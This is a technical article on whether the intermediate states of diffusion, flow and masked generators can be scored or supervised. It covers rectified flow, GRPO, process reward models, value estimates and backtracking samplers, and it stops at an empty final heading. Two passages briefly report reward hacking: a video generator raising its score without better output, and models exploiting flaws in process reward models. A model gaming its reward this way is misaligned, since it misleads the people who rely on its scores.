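# Can the intermediate states of diffusion, flow and masked generators be meaningfully supervised?

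## How diffusion, flow and masked generators work, and what process supervision is

Diffusion models, flow models and masked generators lay out a whole sample at once and then refine it over a series of steps. Researchers call them non-autoregressive, in contrast to the usual kind of language model, which writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time from left to right. MIT's 2026 lecture notes describe diffusion and flow models as the backbone of the best image, audio and video generators. Masked models produce both images and text.

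Process supervision means judging the steps a model takes to reach a result, while outcome supervision means judging only the result. Both terms come from work on language models that solve mathematics problems, where a step is a line of written reasoning. Diffusion, flow and masked generators also work in steps, but each step before the last produces an unfinished sample, called an intermediate state, such as a noisy image or a text with gaps.

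### From noise to an image

Training a flow model starts from a finished image x₀, which most systems first compress into a smaller grid of numbers called a latent, and from a grid ε of the same shape filled with random Gaussian noise. A noise level t between 0 and 1 sets the proportions in which training mixes the two:

x_t = (1 − t)·x₀ + t·ε

The mixture x_t is the image x₀ at t = 0, pure noise ε at t = 1, and a point on the straight line between them at other times. *Flow Straight and Fast* (Liu and Gong, 2022) introduced this method as rectified flow. As t increases, x_t changes at a constant rate, the velocity v = ε − x₀. A neural network receives x_t, t and the text prompt, and learns to predict v by minimizing the squared error. Many pairs of image and noise could have produced the same x_t, so the error is smallest when the network outputs the average velocity over all of them.

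Generation follows the line in reverse. The sampler draws pure noise at t = 1, gets the velocity from the network, and takes a small step of size h against it: x_{t−h} = x_t − h·v. It repeats this until t = 0. For example, if one number in the grid has a true image value of 0.8 and a noise value of −0.4, then at t = 0.5 the mixture is 0.2 and the velocity is −1.2. A step of 0.1 moves the number to 0.32, which matches the mixing formula at t = 0.4.

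The same velocity also gives the predicted clean sample at the end of the path, x̂₀ = x_t − t·v, which in the example is 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8. A real network predicts an average velocity, so its predicted clean sample is also an average, taken over every image that fits the noisy state, and near t = 1 nearly all images fit.

What emerges from the noise first is the broad layout. Savani, Kveton and colleagues (2026), in *Stepwise Credit Assignment for GRPO on Flow-Matching Models*, derive this from the mixing formula. Natural images carry most of their energy in low spatial frequencies, the large shapes and gradients, whereas Gaussian noise is equally strong at all frequencies. The ratio of signal to noise at frequency k is therefore

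((1 − t)/t)² · 1/|k|^α, with α > 0.

The first factor grows from 1/81 at t = 0.9 to 81 at t = 0.1. As it grows, frequency bands rise above the noise one after another, from coarse to fine, so an early state can already contain a picture's composition but nothing usable about its textures.

### Deterministic and stochastic sampling

The sampler described so far contains no chance after the first draw. It solves an ordinary differential equation (ODE), and from any intermediate state it always arrives at the same finished image. A second kind of sampler solves a stochastic differential equation (SDE) and adds fresh noise at every step. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, give a version for rectified flow. For a step of size h toward the clean image it reads

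x_{t−h} = x_t − h·[v + (σ_t²/2t)·ε̂] + σ_t·√h·z

Here ε̂ = x_t + (1 − t)·v is the network's estimate of the noise in the current state, z is new Gaussian noise, and σ_t = a·√(t/(1 − t)), where a is a constant, sets how much new noise is added. The extra term in the brackets removes more of the old noise to compensate for the new. *UniRL-Zero* (2025) describes such a step as adding a little noise and then denoising further than before. With a = 0.7, the number in the example becomes 0.34 plus a random amount with a standard deviation of about 0.22, instead of exactly 0.32.

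Despite this scatter, the two samplers produce the same distribution of states at any given t across many runs. *A Unified Measure-Theoretic View of Diffusion, Score-Based, and Flow Matching Generative Models* (Ranganath and Singhal, 2026) sets out this equivalence and adds that the individual trajectories differ. The SDE doesn't need its own network, because the score it requires (the gradient of the log-density of noisy states) can be obtained by rearranging the velocity, as *GLASS Flows* (2025) points out. Randomness enters the ODE only through the starting noise, but enters the SDE through both the starting noise and every later step, according to *Alleviating Sparse Rewards by Modeling Step-Wise and Long-Term Sampling Effects* (2026). An intermediate state therefore has one possible future under the ODE and many under the SDE.

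Diffusion models are older than flow models and closely related to them. They mix an image x₀ with noise ε as α_t·x₀ + σ_t·ε, with weights that usually follow a curve (σ_t here is a mixing weight, unlike the one in the SDE). Their networks typically predict the noise, whereas a flow network predicts the velocity. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) traces these methods to three traditions, based on learning to remove noise, on the score and on velocities, and shows that all three describe the same evolution of probability from noise to data. *Diffusion Models and Gaussian Flow Matching* (Gao, Hoogeboom and colleagues, 2025) describes diffusion and flow models as the same model with different noise schedules and different weights in the training loss. An argument about the intermediate states of one will therefore usually apply to the other.

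### Filling in masks

A masked generator uses mask symbols instead of continuous noise. It represents an image or a text as a sequence of tokens from a fixed vocabulary and starts with a mask symbol at every position. On the scale used above, this is t = 1, and the sequence with no masks left is t = 0. *Reinforcement Learning Meets Masked Generative Models* (Luo, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes one round for images. The network takes the tokens already in place and outputs, for all masked positions in parallel, a probability for each entry of the vocabulary. The sampler draws a token at each of these positions and uses that token's probability as its confidence. It keeps a preset number of the most confident tokens, masks the others again, and starts the next round. If the tokens drawn at four positions have confidences of 0.9, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3 and the schedule allows two, the sampler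 keeps the first two and discards the others.

Masked diffusion language models generate text by the same principle, but their intermediate states differ from noisy latents in a way that affects how they can be judged. Every number in a latent is provisional until the last step, whereas a half-masked text already contains some readable words, which standard samplers don't change, and the rest are missing. The model can also fill in words in any order, so the digits of an answer can appear before the reasoning that should lead to them.

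### Outcome and process supervision in mathematics

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022) gave the contrast between process and outcome supervision its present form. Using GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues trained two kinds of reward model, which is a model that gives a piece of work a score meant to reflect its quality. Both kinds scored a solution after each step. For the outcome reward model (ORM), the training label at every step was whether the finished solution reached the right answer. For the process reward model (PRM), the label was whether the steps so far were correct. Human annotators supplied the PRM labels by marking the first major mistake in a solution, which their instructions defined as a step that is false or that the solver would have to undo to reach the correct solution.

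The two approaches had similar final-answer error rates, at 23.5% for models trained only on final-answer correctness and 22.3% for models that imitated human solutions. Their reasoning differed more. Among problems with a correct final answer, the best model trained directly on correctness still had a faulty step in 12.4% of cases, compared with 3.8% for the best process-based model. Surprisingly, the outcome reward model (ORM) produced scores that agreed more closely with the human step labels than with the outcome labels it was trained on, though Uesato and colleagues warn that this may be specific to the dataset.

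*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju et al., 2023) used the harder MATH benchmark and far more labels, 800,000 of them on 75,000 solutions. Annotators marked each step as positive, negative or neutral, stopping at the first wrong step. The PRM scored each solution by the probability that every step was right, computed as the product of the step scores. In the tests, a fixed language model wrote many solutions to each problem, and a reward model picked one. The PRM's picks were correct on 78.2% of 500 test problems. On questions from recent science and mathematics exams, the PRM reached 72.9%, the ORM 63.8% and a majority vote 61.3%. The two large reward models were trained on different data, so this comparison alone does not isolate the effect of the form of supervision. A smaller experiment used identical solutions and changed only the labels, and process supervision again did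 better.

Labels of this kind are expensive. *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) replaced the annotators with a computation and redefined the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the correct answer. To measure this, a second language model, the completer, finishes the solution from that step several times (eight in the experiments), and a program checks the answers. If three of eight completions are right, the "soft" label is 3/8 and the "hard" label is 1, because at least one succeeded. Reinforcement learning with these step scores raised the accuracy of Mistral-7B, a small language model, from 77.9% to 84.1% on GSM8K, compared with 81.8% using an ORM. On MATH, accuracy rose from 28.6% to 33.0%, compared with 31.3% using an ORM.

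A human label records whether a line of algebra is valid, whereas a completion label measures how often a particular completer reaches the correct answer from that line. This is close to what reinforcement learning calls the value of a state. An invalid step can score well if the completer tends to repair it, and a valid step can score poorly if the remaining problem is hard. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is noisy but still find it useful.

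Process reward models have since become a standard tool for language models. They help identify which steps deserve credit, but they are learned from imperfect labels. *VeriGate* (2026) cites cases in which a model trained directly on their scores exploited their flaws without reasoning any better.

### Sampling as a sequence of decisions

To apply any of this to an image generator, researchers first describe sampling in reinforcement learning terms. The state is the prompt, the noise level and the current x_t. The action is the next, slightly cleaner sample. The policy, the rule that assigns probabilities to actions, is the generator. The reward is zero until the last step, when a reward model or a program scores the finished image. This description goes back to DDPO, an earlier method for diffusion models. Liu and colleagues use it, as does *DanceGRPO* (Xue, Wu and colleagues, 2025).

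The choice of sampler matters because reinforcement learning tries different actions and makes the better ones more probable. An ODE sampler has only one possible action in each state, so there is nothing to compare. An SDE step draws from a Gaussian with known mean and variance, so the sampler can explore and the training algorithm can compute how probable each step was. Masked generators already sample randomly, but the probability of a step is harder to define. When Luo and colleagues multiplied the probabilities of all the tokens drawn in a round, training went poorly. Tokens that the sampler masks again don't appear in the next state, so many different draws amount to the same action. Counting only the tokens that stay worked better.

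Most current methods then use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for language models. It generates a group of G samples for the same prompt, scores each one, and computes an advantage, a measure of how much better a sample did than its group:

A_i = (r_i − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

Suppose the prompt asks for four clocks. One of the rules that Liu and colleagues use for counting gives an image the reward 1 − |number drawn − number requested| / number requested. A group of four images might come out like this, with a mean reward of 0.75 and a standard deviation of 0.306:

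| Image | Clocks drawn | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1.00 | +0.82 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.00 | +0.82 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.25 | −1.63 |

For each recorded step, training then computes the ratio of the step's probability under the updated model to its probability under the model that produced it, and multiplies this ratio by the advantage. Steps with a positive advantage become more likely and steps with a negative one less likely, within limits that keep each update small.

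### One reward for every step

The table gives one advantage per finished image, but the training formula requires a value for every step, so Flow-GRPO copies the image's advantage to all its steps. Liu and colleagues use ten denoising steps in training (and return to forty when generating images with the trained model), so all ten steps of image 1 receive +0.82 and all ten steps of image 4 receive −1.63. Xue and colleagues do the same, citing the scarcity of rewards. They also start all images in a group from the same noise, because separate starting noise led to unstable training and reward hacking (a rising score without better output) in video generation. Luo and colleagues give every unmasking step the final reward. *Advancing Reasoning in Diffusion Language Models with Denoising Process Rewards* (Xie, Kong and colleagues, 2025) describes how outcome-based GRPO gives every token of a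 response the same advantage in masked language models.

The method is crude, but it works. Flow-GRPO raised the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium from 63% to 95% on GenEval, a benchmark that checks objects, counts, colors and positions, and from 59% to 92% on rendering text correctly. The model can learn even though every step gets the same credit, because over many groups, steps that tend to help appear more often in good images than in bad ones. *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026), a survey, reports that work of this kind has grown rapidly since mid-2025 and now extends to video, speech and 3D objects.

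However, Deng, Yan and colleagues (2026) observe in *DenseGRPO* that the advantage is the same at every timestep, so a step that fixed the layout and a step that sharpened an edge get identical feedback. Savani and colleagues add that when later steps repair a mistake, such as an object's wrong color near t = 1, the good final score reinforces both the mistake and the repair. They propose rewarding each step by its own gain in score, which requires scoring the states before and after it.

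*DeepSeekMath* had already tried such a remedy for language models. In its second version of GRPO, a process reward model scores every reasoning step, and each token's advantage is the sum of the normalized scores from that point on. This version outperformed the one with a single final reward. Applying it to images requires a way to score intermediate states, and the work on math only partly shows what that score should measure. Even for language models that act as agents, *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes that the correctness of a single action is not clear-cut, so developers have to estimate it from outcomes. A reader can at least check whether a line of algebra is correct, but it is unclear what anyone could check in a noisy latent.

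## What a score for an unfinished sample can mean

A high score for an unfinished sample can mean that the sample contains no error yet (consistency), that the finished sample will probably be good (value), or that the last step helped (contribution). The same state can score high on one of these and low on another. Suppose a masked language model has to write a calculation that equals 13, and the text so far is "72 − 68 + [mask]", where the mask stands for one whole number. The finished text earns a reward of 1 if the calculation is right and 0 otherwise. Since 72 − 68 is 4, the model must fill the mask with 9 to earn the reward.

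### Consistency

A state is consistent if at least one completion of it earns the full reward. The puzzle has such a completion, so its consistency score is 1, and writing an 8 in the gap would lower it to 0. When completions can earn partial reward, the natural generalization is the reward of the best possible completion. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) identifies this quantity with the optimal value function of reinforcement learning and distinguishes it from the expected reward used in the paper's own method.

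The definition does not depend on the generator, since arithmetic alone determines whether "72 − 68 + [mask]" can still equal 13. But the answer is often hard to compute, because a program may have to search through all completions. Programs therefore tend to check only whether the state has already broken a rule. This weaker check can miss dead ends. For example, if a Sudoku row holds the digits 1 to 8 and the column through its one free cell already contains a 9, no digit fits in that cell, even though the grid breaks no rule.

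Consistency can't distinguish one noisy latent from another. Gaussian noise can take any value, so for every finished image there is some noise that would turn it into any given latent. As long as one good image exists, every noisy latent is consistent with a good outcome, however unlikely that outcome is.

### Value

The value of a state is the average reward of the finished sample when a given sampler completes it:

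V(x_t) = E[r(x₀) | x_t]

With rewards of 0 and 1, the value of an unfinished sample is its probability of success. If a weak model gives the correct number, 9, a probability of 0.3 at the masked position, the puzzle has a value of 0.3. If a strong model gives 9 a probability of 0.9, the value is 0.9, even though the text and its consistency score are the same.

The soft labels of *Math-Shepherd* are rough estimates of value in this sense. For a state with a true value of 0.3, an estimate from sixteen completions has a standard error of about 0.11. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) therefore trains a model to output a distribution over the probability of success, which is wide where the estimate is unreliable. When such models picked one of 16 candidate solutions to visual math problems, average accuracy was 1.3 to 3.4 points higher than with ordinary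 process reward models, depending on the underlying network.

The score of an unfinished sample depends on the sampler's settings as well as its network. *UnMaskFork* (Misaki and Akiba, 2026) defines the value of a partly masked text relative to a choice of network, temperature (how random the draws are) and rule for which positions to fill next. The paper tests LLaDA, a masked diffusion language model, on 100 programming tasks from each of several benchmarks, always starting from a fully masked answer and keeping the best of several attempts. When LLaDA filled in its most confident tokens first, it solved 13% of the LiveCodeBench tasks and 63% of the HumanEval+ tasks. When it filled positions in random order, it solved 2% and 23%. The network and the starting state were the same, so the difference came from how the sampler filled the gaps.

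A second model can also take over a half-finished text. Misaki and Akiba's search method lets two masked models, LLaDA and Dream-Coder, continue each other's partial outputs, and uses test cases to find promising combinations. It solved 28% of the LiveCodeBench tasks, compared with 19% when the two models worked separately on the same total budget and the better answer counted.

For a noisy latent, the choice of sampler matters just as much. The value is the reward of a single image under an ODE sampler and the average reward over many images under an SDE sampler. It can also be defined as the average reward over all the finished images that could have produced the latent when mixed with noise. *Stitched Value Model for Diffusion Alignment* (2026) uses this last definition for training because it requires only finished images and noise, and notes that it matches the value under actual sampling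 only if the sampler is exact. Real samplers are not exact, because their networks are imperfect and they take a limited number of steps.

The value of an unfinished sample depends on both its current state and the sampler that will finish it. A score of 0.3 means little unless we know which sampler that is, and the score becomes outdated when training changes the sampler.

### The soft form of value

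A generator that chases reward alone can drift toward unnatural samples. Many methods therefore aim for a reward-tilted distribution, which keeps the generator's own probabilities p but gives extra weight to samples with a high reward:

p*(x₀) ∝ p(x₀)·exp(r(x₀)/β)

The temperature β sets the strength of the tilt, and a lower β tilts more. Uehara, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Alignment in Diffusion Models with Reward-Guided Generation*, explain that this distribution maximizes the expected reward minus β times the KL divergence from p, a measure of how far the new distribution has moved from the old one. To reach it step by step, a sampler needs the soft value:

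V_β(x_t) = β·log E[exp(r(x₀)/β) | x_t]

The sampler then multiplies the probability of each possible next state x_s by exp((V_β(x_s) − V_β(x_t))/β). In the puzzle, with the weak model and β = 1, the soft value is log(0.7 + 0.3e), or about 0.42. The multiplication raises the probability of writing 9 from 0.3 to 0.54.

The soft value is never lower than the ordinary value, because the exponential gives more weight to high rewards. *Stitched Value Model for Diffusion Alignment* shows that when β is large relative to the rewards, the gap is roughly the variance of the final reward divided by 2β. In the puzzle, the variance is 0.21, so this approximation gives a soft value of 0.405 at β = 1, close to the exact 0.42. The gap vanishes as β grows, and *VaLoP* (Kim, 2026) relies on this to estimate the ordinary value instead of the soft one. As β shrinks toward 0, the soft value approaches the reward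 of the best completion. In the puzzle, it is 0.88 at β = 0.1 and approaches 1, which is the consistency score.

Using the ordinary value in place of the soft value is riskiest near t = 1, where the final reward varies most, although *Stitched Value Model for Diffusion Alignment* reports that the ordinary value still gave mostly the right ranking. In a continuous latent, the sampler cannot list all possible next states, so it follows the gradient of the soft value. In Kim's version of this rule, the predicted clean sample shifts by (t²/(1 − t))·∇V_β(x_t)/β. The factor t²/(1 − t) is 8.1 at t = 0.9 and 0.011 at t = 0.1, so a gradient of the same size moves the prediction much further early in sampling.

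### Contribution

The contribution of a step from x_t to x_s is the value after the step minus the value before it, V(x_s) − V(x_t), with both values measured for the same sampler. It depends on the previous state as well as the current one. If the weak model reached the puzzle from "72 − [mask] + [mask]", which had a value of 0.1, writing 68 contributed +0.2. If it came from "[mask] − 68 + [mask]", which had a value of 0.5 because the model is good at finding easier pairs, such as 80 and 1, writing 72 contributed −0.2. The consistency score was 1 before and after the step in both cases.

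For the step that fills the last gap, the contribution also depends on the model:

| Last number | Consistency afterwards | Contribution, weak model | Contribution, strong model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 | +0.7 | +0.1 |
| Any other | 0 | −0.3 | −0.9 |

The weak model writes 9 with probability 0.3, so its average contribution is 0.3·0.7 − 0.7·0.3 = 0. The average is always zero, because the value of a state is the average value of the states that can follow it. Contribution is therefore the same as advantage in reinforcement learning, which is how much better an action is than the average action from the same state. The strong model gets little credit for a correct step because it takes that step nine times out of ten. Under an ODE sampler every contribution is zero, because the starting noise determines the image and so the value never changes during sampling.

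Soft values obey a similar rule, the soft Bellman equation, in which exp(V_β/β) before a step equals its average after the step. *Derivative-Free Guidance in Continuous and Discrete Diffusion Models with Soft Value-Based Decoding* (2024) uses this equation to learn soft values backward from the finished samples, one noise level at a time.

Contributions can also guide sampling without training the generator. *Stitched Value Model for Diffusion Alignment* describes a method called FK steering, which keeps several unfinished images in parallel. After each step, the method weights every image by the exponential of its contribution and resamples the set in proportion to the weights. This tends to copy images that have just improved and drop those that have got worse.

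### Does process supervision carry over?

The case for extending process supervision from left-to-right language models to diffusion, flow and masked generators assumes that the process divides into separable steps, that each step has content someone can judge, and that errors persist to the end. If all three assumptions hold, anyone who finds an early error can tell that the result will be bad and where the process went wrong.

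**Separable steps.** A sampler produces a latent x_t after every denoising step, but noisy latents satisfy this premise only formally, because the number of steps is a setting and a step need not correspond to any one decision about the picture. In Sudoku, each filled cell is a decision. Half-masked text is harder to divide, because one unmasking round can fill in words in several sentences, so a round doesn't match a step of reasoning. *Test-Time Scaling with Diffusion Language Models via Reward-Guided Stitching* (2026) avoids this problem by letting the masked model finish before splitting the text into sentences and scoring each one with an existing process reward model. Good sentences from failed attempts can then be reused, but the scores apply to steps of the argument, not to the generator's intermediate states.

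Intermediate states differ in how much content they give someone to judge. A program can check exactly whether a partial Sudoku grid breaks any rules. A latent near t = 1 shows at most a rough layout. Half-masked text lies in between. Anyone can read "72 − 68 + [mask] = 13", but the equation is neither true nor false until a number replaces the mask.

Standard masked samplers don't change a token once it is revealed, so one wrong digit in a Sudoku grid rules out a correct solution. In text, a wrong token also stays, but the model can sometimes choose the remaining tokens so that the final answer is still right. Misaki and Akiba found that masked models wrote worse programs when sampling was more random, and they suspect that early errors spread through the later steps. In a noisy latent, later steps can repair an early flaw, so the finished image may not show it.

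The premises can fail even for ordinary left-to-right text. *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (2025) describes splitting reasoning at sentence boundaries, line breaks or explicit step markers, and scoring the pieces with a language model as judge, rules that matched intermediate results, or measures of the model's uncertainty. None of these gave a useful training signal for any of three model sizes on either of two datasets. Plausible rewards also looked very different for different kinds of problem, such as linear algebra and logical inference.

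A good reply to these objections is that value requires only separable steps. A state's value is the average final reward a given sampler reaches from it, and this average exists whether or not anyone can make sense of the state. If later steps repair a flaw, the average already includes the repair. Nobody has to judge a noisy latent to learn its value, either, because a network can be trained with squared error to predict from the latent the reward of the finished image it came from. *Stitched Value Model for Diffusion Alignment* proves that the best possible network of this kind outputs exactly E[r(x₀) | x_t]. A common shortcut applies the reward model to the predicted clean sample instead.

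Scoring an unfinished sample by its value works, but it gives up part of what made process supervision attractive. A value is the expected final reward, so it inherits every flaw of that reward and cannot separate a sound route to a high reward from an unsound one that succeeds equally often. It therefore doesn't guarantee the sounder reasoning that Uesato and colleagues obtained with process supervision, although such reasoning may still emerge in practice, as it partly did in the scores of their outcome reward model.

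### Backtracking when the values are wrong

Learned values are never exact, and guiding every step with them can turn small errors into large ones. In an example from Rohatgi and colleagues, a string of the letters a, b and c earns a reward of 1 if it contains no c. Correct guidance would produce a and b equally often. If the estimated value is 10% too high after every a, the sampler picks a with probability 0.524. Over 400 letters this produces about ten extra a's, roughly one standard deviation, and the distortion is worse for longer strings. Their remedy, VGB (value-guided sampling with stochastic backtracking), deletes the latest letter with a probability that depends on the estimated values.

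*VGB for Masked Diffusion Model* (Jeon, Vuong and Tao, 2026) extends the method to masked generators, where the sampler can remove any token, not just the latest one. In the simplest version, each move either fills one masked position or re-masks one filled position. The weight for filling a position with a particular token is the model's probability for that token times the estimated value of the resulting state. The weight for re-masking a position rises with the estimated value of what would remain, so the sampler is more likely to remove a token if the rest looks better without it. Another factor, which depends on how many positions are filled, balances filling against re-masking. A basic version without this factor takes exponentially long to converge.

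If complete sequences get their exact reward, the method is guaranteed in the long run to sample them in proportion to the model's probability times the reward. This holds even if the values of unfinished states are very inaccurate, provided they stay positive wherever success is still possible. With a reward of 0 for invalid sequences and 1 for valid ones, invalid sequences have zero probability.

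The speed guarantee has stricter conditions. The estimate for every reachable unfinished state must be within a factor κ of its true value and between two fixed positive bounds. For a sequence of n tokens, the number of moves needed then grows as κ⁴·n² times a constant that depends on the bounds, ignoring logarithmic terms. Best-of-N sampling, which generates N complete samples and keeps the best, can need exponentially many samples.

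For Sudoku, Jeon and colleagues replace the learned value with a rule check, which returns 1 if the partial grid breaks no rule and 0 otherwise. They acknowledge that this score can be far from the true value. A grid that breaks no rule but can't be completed gets a 1 although its true value is 0, and no factor κ can account for that difference. The speed guarantee therefore doesn't cover this setup, but the guarantee about the final distribution does.

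The comparison used a budget equivalent to 16 complete samples and included a variant with momentum, which tends to keep filling or keep masking for several moves and so wastes less time going back and forth. Besides Sudoku, the table shows a molecule task (QM9) that used a small learned value model. A molecule counts as a success if its drug-likeness score would put it in the top 5% of the unguided model's output.

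| Method | Sudoku solved | Successful molecules |
|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 92.9% | 3.2% |
| Best of 16 | 99.3% | 41.0% |
| Guidance without backtracking | 86.9% | 39.1% |
| VGB | 92.0% | 61.3% |
| VGB with momentum | 100.0% | 90.6% |

On Sudoku, the rule check without backtracking did worse than no guidance, and plain VGB roughly matched the unguided model. The momentum variant solved every puzzle, but best-of-16, which doesn't check partial grids, came within a point of it. The learned values for molecules brought much larger gains, but the unguided model was also far weaker on molecules and had more room to improve, so the comparison doesn't show that values are better guides than rule checks.

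A rule check can also be exact without measuring quality. In another task, the model had to write a one-sentence story without the letter "e". Any text that has avoided the letter so far can be completed without it, so the check never passes a partial text that is bound to fail. All the guided methods succeeded every time, compared with 0.1% for best-of-16. But a language model judge rated the guided stories at 5.7 to 5.9 out of 10, and the few successful best-of-16 stories at 7.0.

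Errors also need not persist if the sampler can backtrack. In a test on bracket strings with a corrupted stretch in the middle, masked VGB repaired 99.4% of the strings in about 30 moves on average. The left-to-right version, which must delete everything after an error to reach it, repaired 25.6% in about 128 moves. Jeon and colleagues have not yet applied the method to larger mathematics or programming benchmarks, and they name the cost of training good value models for long sequences and large vocabularies as a key limitation.

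## Scoring the clean sample that the model predicts

Most image reward models are trained only on finished images, so they can't score noisy latents reliably. The usual workaround is to predict the clean sample from the latent and score that prediction with an ordinary reward model. This needs no new reward model and, in its simplest form, no extra pass through the generator. However, the generator predicts an average of many possible clean images, and the reward of that average can differ greatly from the average of their rewards.

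### Why the prediction is an average

With the true velocity v = ε − x₀, the one-step estimate x_t − t·v recovers the image exactly:

x_t − t·v = (1 − t)·x₀ + t·ε − t·ε + t·x₀ = x₀

The network supplies only an average velocity, and because the formula is linear in v, the result is an average image:

x̂₀ = x_t − t·v(x_t, t) = E[x₀ | x_t]

Tweedie's formula, a result from statistics about data with added Gaussian noise, reaches the same average by another route:

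E[x₀ | x_t] = (x_t + t²·∇log p_t(x_t)) / (1 − t)

Here p_t is the density of noisy states at noise level t, and the gradient of its logarithm points toward more probable states. The formula shifts x_t in that direction, then divides by 1 − t because mixing with noise shrank the image by that factor. The result is an average of the clean images compatible with x_t. If half of them show a dog on the left and half show it on the right, the average shows two faint dogs.

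The main text of the paper by Savani and colleagues mistakenly subtracts t times the predicted noise instead of t times the velocity, which would give (1 − t)·x̂₀, a faded copy of the prediction. Their appendix has the correct formula. Text-to-image systems usually use classifier-free guidance, which exaggerates the prompt's influence on the velocity, so the prediction is no longer an exact average.

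### The reward of an average

A one-number example makes the problem visible. Suppose a finished sample is either −1 or +1, with equal probability. A noisy state x_t then comes from one of two bell curves of width t, centered at −(1 − t) and +(1 − t). Comparing their heights at x_t gives the probability of each origin, and the average of the two possible samples works out to

x̂₀ = tanh((1 − t)·x_t / t²)

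At t = 0.8 and x_t = 0.2, the predicted clean sample is tanh(0.0625), or about 0.06. The probability that the sample is +1 is about 0.53, so the state gives little information about the outcome. The prediction is therefore close to 0, where there are no real samples.

If the reward is r(x) = x², both real samples score 1, so the value of the state is 1, but the prediction scores 0.06², or about 0.004. The reward r(x) = 1 also gives both real samples a score of 1, but it gives the prediction a score of 1 too. Two reward models can therefore agree on every finished sample and still score an unfinished one very differently, because the one-step score depends on how they treat inputs that never occur as finished samples.

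The difference E[r(x₀) | x_t] − r(x̂₀) is known as the Jensen gap. *Sample-Efficient Diffusion-based Reinforcement Learning with Critic Guidance* (2026) derives a bound on it for smooth rewards, whose gradient changes by at most L per unit of distance. Such a reward exceeds its straight-line approximation around x̂₀ by at most L/2 times the squared distance from x̂₀. Averaged over all compatible samples, the straight-line part cancels, which leaves

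E[r(x₀) | x_t] − r(x̂₀) ≤ (L/2) · (total variance of x₀ given x_t)

For x², L is 2 and the variance is about 0.996, which equals the gap in the example. With x_t still at 0.2, the gap falls to 0.60 at t = 0.4 and 0.001 at t = 0.2, because by then the state almost determines which sample it came from. The bound doesn't help with a reward that counts objects, because that reward jumps from one number to the next and so has no finite L.

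The shrinking gap also distorts comparisons between noise levels. In the example with x², the one-step score climbs from nearly 0 to 1 during sampling, although the value stays at 1. A method that rewarded each step for the rise in this score would reward sharper predictions even when the expected result hadn't improved.

Diffusion posterior sampling (DPS), which steers a latent along the gradient of r(x̂₀), has the same weakness. In the example it would push x_t away from 0, although no finished sample scores better than any other. *VaLoP* proves that the true value gradient equals (1 − t)/t² times the covariance between the clean sample and its reward, and that DPS misses the part of this covariance due to the reward's curvature, which is zero for a linear reward. On the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5, a single DPS step at high noise raised a human-preference score less than half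 as much as a step at low noise.

Increasing the guidance strength doesn't help. *Lookahead Sample Reward Guidance for Test-Time Scaling of Diffusion Models* (2026) analyzes methods that use a linear approximation of the reward around x̂₀. Their error in estimating the expected future reward has a lower bound that grows in proportion to the guidance strength, so they typically can't use strong guidance.

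*Reward Score Matching* (2026), which classifies reward-based training methods by how they estimate value, describes several that train a small extra network to predict the shortcut's Jensen gap and correct for it. This makes the shortcut less appealing, because the correction has to be learned for each reward.

### Looking further ahead

A sharper prediction requires more denoising. The sampler can run several ODE steps from x_t to t = 0 and score the result. Each step recomputes the velocity at a less noisy state, which is compatible with fewer finished samples. In the example, one step from t = 0.8 ends at 0.06, two equal steps end at 0.46, and four end at almost exactly 1.

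The full look-ahead removes the blur but introduces a different error. Suppose the reward is 1 for a finished sample of +1 and 0 for anything else. The ODE takes any positive x_t to +1, so the full look-ahead scores the state 1, but the average reward over all samples compatible with the state is only 0.53. It would also score x_t = 0.01 as 1 and x_t = −0.01 as 0, although their expected rewards are almost the same.

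To estimate the average itself, a sampler can complete the state several times with fresh noise and average the rewards. Suppose a sampler with ten equal steps has reached t = 0.8, so that eight steps remain. The four estimators then compare as follows:

| Estimator | Score for x² (average reward 1) | Score for +1 (average reward 0.53) | Random error for +1 | Extra network passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
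| One step | 0.004 | 0 | none | 0 |
| Two ODE steps | 0.21 | 0 | none | 1 |
| All eight ODE steps | 1 | 1 | none | 7 |
| 16 random completions | 1 | 0.53 on average | about 0.12 | 112 |

The one-step estimate needs no extra model evaluations because the sampler already computes the velocity. Random completions also need 16 reward evaluations instead of one, which adds substantial computation when the reward model is large.

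Whether the full look-ahead is biased depends on which sampler will finish the image. For an ODE sampler, the score of 1 is the state's exact value. Methods such as Flow-GRPO train with random steps but usually generate images with the ODE afterward, so a full look-ahead measures what the state would become under the sampler people will use. It does not reliably predict what a stochastic sampler will do next.

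Full look-ahead takes a lot of computation when a method repeats it often. *Composing and Steering Diffusion Models with Generalized Feynman-Kac Correctors* (2026) finishes denoising every candidate at each of 51 evenly spaced times, in a demonstration on a toy distribution with a known density. *Diamond Maps* (2026) argues that a true value estimate has to account for all possible futures. It tries to make this practical with stochastic flow maps, which are networks meant to jump from a noisy state to varied finished samples without the usual long chain of steps.

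Another compromise is to denoise only part of the way before scoring. *VaLoP* takes one ODE step from noise level t to a lower level s, giving (s/t)·x_t + (1 − s/t)·x̂₀, and scores the result with a learned value model. At s = 0 this is the same as scoring the predicted clean sample, and at s = t it is the same as applying the value model directly to x_t. Two human-preference scores peaked when s was between 0.6t and 0.8t and fell toward both ends.

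Few-step models, which developers distill from ordinary diffusion models to produce an image in one to four steps, hardly need look-ahead. In *Aligning Few-Step Diffusion Models with Dense Reward Difference Learning*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2024) report that these models' one-step predictions stay highly accurate even early in sampling, and therefore use them as stand-ins for the final image. Distillation trains the network to produce a plausible image directly, so its output is no longer the average that Tweedie's formula describes.

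### Choosing candidates during search

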